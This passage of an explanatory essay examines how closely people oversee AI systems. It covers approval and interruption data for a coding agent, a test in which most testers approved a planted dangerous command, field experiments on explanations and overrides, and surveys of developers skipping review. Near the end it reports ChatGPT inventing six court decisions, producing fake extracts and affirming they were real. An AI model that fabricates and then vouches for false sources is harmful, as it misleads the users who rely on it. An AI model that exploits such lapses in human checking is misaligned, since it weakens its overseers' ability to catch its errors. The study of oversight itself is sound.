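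The checking rule suggests that a persuasive explanation would matter most when a system is already good. Khanna and colleagues found that explanations of wrong advice raised the accuracy that medical students implicitly attributed to GPT-4o from 75.8 to 79.2 per cent. For a loan officer with the costs in the table above, a check would be worth more than €100 at either figure, so the officer should keep checking. But if the officer believed the system was right 98 per cent of the time, and an explanation raised that belief to 99.2 per cent, the apparent value of a check would fall from €10 to €4. The officer would then stop checking, because a check costs €5, even though the belief rose by only 1.2 percentage points, compared with 3.4 among the students.

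A direct test would give people systems of different accuracy, each with and without explanations. It would be expensive at accuracies close to those of real systems, because wrong recommendations would be rare. To observe 200 of them in one group, researchers would need 800 decisions with a system that is right 75 per cent of the time, or 25 recruiters reviewing 32 résumés each. With a system that is right 99 per cent of the time, they would need 20,000 decisions and 625 recruiters. Researchers could study checking with far fewer people by recording whether each person opens the payslip, which they can observe on every file, including those where the recommendation is right.

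## What use outside the laboratory shows

Some companies have large records of how closely people supervise an AI system, because their software stores every approval. Until August 2026, Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI developer Anthropic, by default asked users for approval before each action, such as running a command or changing a file. Users could also turn on automatic approval and interrupt the agent if something looked wrong.

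### Fewer approvals, more interruptions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes how supervision changes as people gain experience with Claude Code. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had risen to over 40 per cent. Interruptions also rose, from 5 per cent of turns (the stretches of work between the agent starting and stopping) among people with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users.

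These figures may mean that people scrutinise the agent less. Users who turn on automatic approval may see a command only after it has run, if at all, instead of having it on screen beforehand. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that in more than 90 per cent of turns, even experienced users don't intervene. Many interruptions aren't about catching errors either. In 32 per cent of interruptions, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections. In 14 per cent, they already had enough help or wanted to do the next step themselves. If these percentages also apply to experienced users, they interrupt fewer than 3 turns in 100 to correct the agent or give it missing information.

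Anthropic interprets the same figures as a change in how experienced users oversee the agent, not necessarily a decline in oversight. New users stop a bad action by refusing to approve it, which doesn't count as an interruption. With automatic approval, interrupting is the main way to stop the agent, so people who still pay attention will do it more often. Anthropic therefore takes the rise in interruptions as a sign of some active monitoring.

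That may be right, but the rise doesn't show that anybody watches more closely than before. Suppose people interrupt 1 per cent of turns when they approve each step and 21 per cent when they don't, however experienced they are. If we treat shares of sessions as shares of turns, moving from 20 to 40 per cent automatic approval would by itself raise the overall interruption rate from 5 to 9 per cent. Separate interruption rates for the two kinds of session would show how much of the rise comes from the move to automatic approval.

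The experienced users may also have differed from other users from the start. The data cover accounts opened after 19 September 2025, and the report appeared in February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. People who found the agent unreliable had probably stopped using it long before reaching 750 sessions.

As the checking rule showed, less supervision can be sensible when a system is accurate or its errors are easy to undo. Among agents that other companies built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8 per cent of actions appeared to be irreversible. Within Anthropic, the agent's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. We would expect this pattern if people were intervening less because the system had improved, but the success rate can't account for errors that nobody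 noticed.

Anthropic also found that some form of human involvement accompanied 87 per cent of the agents' actions on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but only 67 per cent on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This difference is harder to justify, because complex tasks probably produce more errors. However, they also involve many more steps, which makes it impractical to approve each one. A language model classified the actions individually and could not see whether a person reviewed the finished work later.

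### Approving 97 per cent of requests

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported that users approved 97 per cent of permission prompts but rejected 39 per cent of the plans the agent presented for approval. Anthropic suggests that many users click through the permission prompts by reflex.

The contrast with plans is informative because the same kind of user responds to both. A plan describes what the agent would do, so users can compare it with what they wanted, whereas a command may be a line of code whose effect depends on files they can't see. But users can reject a plan because they prefer another approach, so the 39 per cent doesn't show that they are good at finding errors in plans.

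The 97 per cent approval rate also doesn't show that users are bad at finding dangerous commands, because when such commands are rare, stopping them barely changes the rate. Suppose 100 of every 100,000 commands are dangerous. If users stop 14 of these and also refuse 2,986 harmless commands, they approve 97.0 per cent of all commands. If they stop all 100 and refuse the same number of harmless ones, they approve 96.9 per cent.

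The 97 per cent figure covers only requests that prompted the user, so it also excludes many commands that users had decided not to review. By June 2026, about half of the active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let certain commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

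Along with its August figures, Anthropic published a test of whether people would notice a planted dangerous request. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, so approving it did no harm.

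Only 143 of the 1,053 testers, or 13.6 per cent, stopped the command. The share fell from about 17 per cent early in a session to about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The margin of error on the overall figure is about two percentage points.

It is less clear how well the figure applies to people at work. The testers were not working on their own code, so they had little to lose if a command deleted something. By the checking rule, careful reading would have taken time and brought them almost no benefit. Developers who could lose a week's work might read more carefully. But the testers knew somebody was assessing them, which could have made them more careful than usual.

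The fall from 17 to 5 per cent has two possible explanations. Dozens of harmless prompts may have made the testers less attentive, which would fit the older research on monitoring. Or the late group may have contained more careless people from the start, because people who click quickly get through more prompts. This second explanation remains possible unless the vendor chose the position of the dangerous command at random and every session was long enough to reach it.

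Anthropic also had an interest in finding that people performed poorly, because it published the study to support a product change that replaced most approval requests with an automated check. In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, a comment on the announcement, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that constant requests to click "OK" won't produce safe behaviour, but he wants more independent confirmation of the company's security claims.

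In an independent experiment by Yan, cited in *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026), 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The participants had explicitly approved most of the actions that went beyond what the agent should have done. It would therefore be hard to attribute the testers' poor performance entirely to Anthropic's choice of test.

Neither of Anthropic's data sets compares requests with and without an explanation. They show that people can approve a long series of actions with little scrutiny, but not whether a written reason beside each command would have made them read the command or reassured them further.

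### Overruling a model that people can read

A field experiment at the fashion company Tapestry addresses that question more directly. Tapestry's employees decide how many of each product to send to each shop, with advice from a model. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) compares the decisions they made with advice from two different models.

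Brown describes two models in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*. One was a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales, which employees could easily understand. The other was a machine learning model that used 16 weeks of sales along with promotions, holidays and other information, and employees couldn't follow how it reached its recommendations. Each model was used for half of the decisions.

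Employees overruled the readable model more often. Where the two models performed similarly, this led to more products out of stock, fewer sales and less revenue. Interviews with ten of the decision makers suggested a reason. When a recommendation surprised them, they made up a story about how the inputs had produced it, then rejected it because they thought they had found its flaw. DeStefano and colleagues call this "overconfident troubleshooting".

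This is the opposite of overreliance. The experiments on written explanations mostly found that reasons made people more willing to accept advice, whereas here seeing the rule led people to dispute it. The Tapestry result is also a problem for the proposal to replace complex models with readable ones. A bank that switched to a readable model would have to measure both how many errors its officers caught and how many correct recommendations they overturned.

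The study can't show that readability alone caused the difference, because the models differed in other ways. Employees knew respected colleagues had helped develop and test the complex model, and the interviews suggest that this made them more willing to accept it. An employee who knew a big promotion was about to start might also have had good reason to distrust a model that only averaged past sales. A cleaner test would keep one model and change only whether people could see its reasons.

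Even a record of every override before and after such a change would need careful interpretation. Suppose a bank's model makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Officers override 120 recommendations before the bank adds reasons and 70 afterwards. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Without reasons | With reasons, good case | With reasons, bad case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 30 | 30 | 10 |
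| Right recommendations overridden | 90 | 40 | 60 |
| All overrides | 120 | 70 | 70 |
| Correct final decisions | 890 | 940 | 900 |

The officers may be catching as many errors as before and making fewer mistakes of their own, or they may be missing 40 of the 50 errors instead of 20. The override log looks the same either way, so the bank can tell which has happened only if it knows which recommendations were wrong.

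### Loan decisions and employment services

In a field experiment described in *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang worked with a large Asian microloan company and varied how much information its evaluators saw and whether they got machine-generated explanations. Neither explanations alone nor a large amount of information alone helped the evaluators improve on the final outcomes. When they had both, their decisions became more accurate and showed less gender bias.

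Lu and Zhang attribute the improvement to evaluators thinking more deeply about the case and reconsidering it, which helped them notice correlations they would have overlooked. This fits the laboratory evidence that explanations work better when people have something to compare them with, here a fuller file.

A lender can also encourage checking without changing the explanation. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes another field experiment by Lu, in which loan officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when they were encouraged to evaluate AI recommendations critically. In some cases, disagreeing with the system led to better outcomes for both lenders and borrowers. The result is promising for human oversight, but the encouragement may become less effective after months of routine work.

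In public administration, explanations seem to have distracted people. In *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It*, Wan, Belo and colleagues (2024) gave counsellors at a public employment service a prediction model as a decision aid. They argue that when the model's apparent reasoning conflicts with a counsellor's beliefs, an explanation draws attention to the disputed feature and away from other relevant ones. For example, a counsellor who thinks age hardly matters might see it listed first in the explanation and spend the whole appointment on it. The counsellor may also treat age as a cause of the outcome, although a feature attribution describes only how the model used it.

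*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022) reports a field experiment in which decision makers interpreted feature-based explanations through their existing beliefs. This led to confirmation bias and changed their confidence in the predictions unevenly. Even a numerically correct attribution can have this effect, because readers have to supply their own account of how the feature is connected to the outcome.

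### What people report about their own checking

Records of behaviour rarely show why someone skipped a check. A 2025 survey by Lee and colleagues asked 319 knowledge workers about their critical thinking when using generative AI. People who were more confident in the AI reported less critical thinking, according to the summary in *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026).

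Confidence in the AI may lead people to think less about its output. Or examining the output closely may lower people's confidence because they find more mistakes. People may also be confident mainly on tasks that the AI does well, where less thinking is sensible. A survey taken at one time can't distinguish between these explanations.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent produced, 61 per cent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Reviewing code and reviewing actions are separate tasks, because a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code. The 61 per cent figure is not a measure of carelessness, because it includes people who readily approve requests to read a file but examine every request to delete one.

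Developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of worrying practices, approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. This is probably because heavy users both hear about more incidents and approve more requests. Still, the result gives little support to the hope that people who are aware of a risk will guard against it, a hope that is part of the EU AI Act's approach to oversight.

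Salerno and colleagues asked about attention more directly. They interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed 115 others, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions.

| What people reported | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
| They approve requests by default | 20.6% |
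| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They sometimes cut short or skip their review of the agent's reasoning | 42.1% |

At least 22 per cent of these people reported paying close attention but did not report reading the requests carefully. People evidently mean different things by attention, and some may mean that they look up when a request seems unusual. In the same survey, 76.6 per cent reported checking an agent's requests more carefully when they involved writing or deleting something or gaining extra privileges. This is a sensible use of effort if people can recognise the risky requests at a glance.

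The last row of the table concerns explanations. Coding agents often display their reasoning as they work, and two thirds of the full sample reported checking the reasoning, the logs or the agent's sequence of actions. But people also skipped this text because they were tired, short of time or overloaded with information. One interviewee felt that following it too closely would make him "more of a maintainer of AI" than someone who benefits from it.

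Deadlines had a similar effect. Another interviewee said they had three hours to deliver a piece of work, so they generated it, tested it and shipped it without reading anything. A log would record this as an ordinary approval, so interviews are one of the few ways to learn about such pressures.

### Lapses that people can't report

Salerno and colleagues think the share of people who have become less careful is higher than the 33.6 per cent who admitted it. Some may be too embarrassed to say so, and people who miss an error usually don't know they missed it, so they can't report it. In Anthropic's test, 910 testers approved a dangerous command. If asked that evening whether they had approved anything dangerous, most of those who hadn't read the prompt would have honestly answered no.

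People can also misjudge what they experience directly. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which experienced open-source developers believed that AI tools had made them faster, although they took 19 per cent longer to finish their tasks. A missing check is harder to notice than a feeling of being busy or productive, particularly for people who did some checking, like the programmers whose tests missed silent defects.

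Recruiters face a similar problem, but AI influences them before they make a decision. For *Resume-ing Control*, Surati, Bellini and Black (2026) interviewed 22 recruiting professionals in the United States, who believed they had the final say over whom to hire. But generative AI had often helped define the job's requirements, written the criteria for judging interviews and summarised what candidates said.

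A recruiter who reads such a summary can check whether the recommendation follows from it, but not whether the summary left out a candidate's best answer. The recruiter may sincerely report making an independent decision, because the AI system never recommended anything. For the same reason, a count of overrides would miss the summary's influence. Surati and colleagues acknowledge that the recruiters described past work from memory and that three withheld details because of company policy.

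Another difficulty with surveys is that language models can now fill them in. Wu and colleagues kept 203 of the 583 submissions they received. They removed 251 because the respondents had finished too quickly, and five because the respondents identified themselves as bots or language models. One rejected answer began "A strong survey response would be:".

### Counting incidents

When an unchecked output does serious harm, the case may reach a newspaper, a court or a public database. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) used three language models to judge, from titles and descriptions, whether each of 1,339 incidents from the AI Incident Database involved overreliance. All three models agreed that 147 incidents, or 11 per cent, did. The number of such incidents per year has grown as more people have used AI.

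The 11 per cent is a share of reported incidents, and depends on what the descriptions mention. If a reporter didn't ask whether anyone had reviewed the output, the models had no basis for a judgement. The models' instructions also defined overreliance broadly, to include cases in which an AI system decided alone where human judgement was needed. A bank that refused loans automatically could therefore count as overreliant even though no officer had accepted a wrong recommendation.

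Incident reports can't show how often people fail to check. The number of reports is roughly

N × (1 − a) × m × h × r,

where N is the number of times people use AI systems, a is the systems' accuracy, m is the share of errors that people miss, h is the share of missed errors that cause visible harm, and r is the share of those that somebody reports. If use grows tenfold while people learn to miss only half as many errors, the number of reports still rises fivefold. To work out m from the count, one would need to know the other four quantities, and nobody has good estimates of them across all uses of AI.

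Some kinds of error are much more likely to become known than others. Invented citations in court filings are an example, because the opposing side has a reason to look up every case and the judge's response is usually public. Even so, any count of these filings includes only the ones that somebody caught.

### Six decisions that did not exist

Ibrahim and colleagues mention a case in which lawyers filed a brief that cited six non-existent decisions. The lawyers represented a passenger who was suing the airline Avianca in New York over an injury. One of them had used ChatGPT to look for precedents, and the airline's lawyers could not find several of the decisions he cited. When the judge ordered copies, the passenger's lawyers filed what appeared to be extracts, which ChatGPT had also generated.

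Judge Castel's order of June 2023 describes how the lawyer had tried to check the decisions. He asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. He asked whether the others were fake, and the reply was that they were real and available in reputable legal databases. He later testified that he had not believed ChatGPT could invent cases. The judge imposed a penalty of $5,000 on the two lawyers and their firm.

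Checking would have been easy. A lawyer can look up a citation in a legal database within minutes and will almost certainly discover if the decision doesn't exist, so in the checking rule c was small and d was close to 1. L included the client's case and the lawyer's reputation. He misjudged a, which he took to be close to 1 for the existence of a case. He did try to check, but he relied on the same system that had made the error.

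ChatGPT also gave the lawyer something like an explanation. It produced plausible but false summaries and extracts that looked like supporting evidence, and then confirmed that they were genuine. This text gave him nothing independent to compare with the citations. It may have reassured him, but he might have filed the brief without it, since he already believed that the system could not invent a case. A single incident cannot show whether the text made a difference, because no second lawyer received the same citations without it.

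The 147 incidents don't settle the question either. The three language models searched for signs that people had relied on a system without adequate checks, but did not record whether the system had explained its output. Someone could search the original reports for explanations, but many reports would not mention them. Even a complete list would contain only failures and omit the cases where an explanation led someone to catch an error before it did harm.
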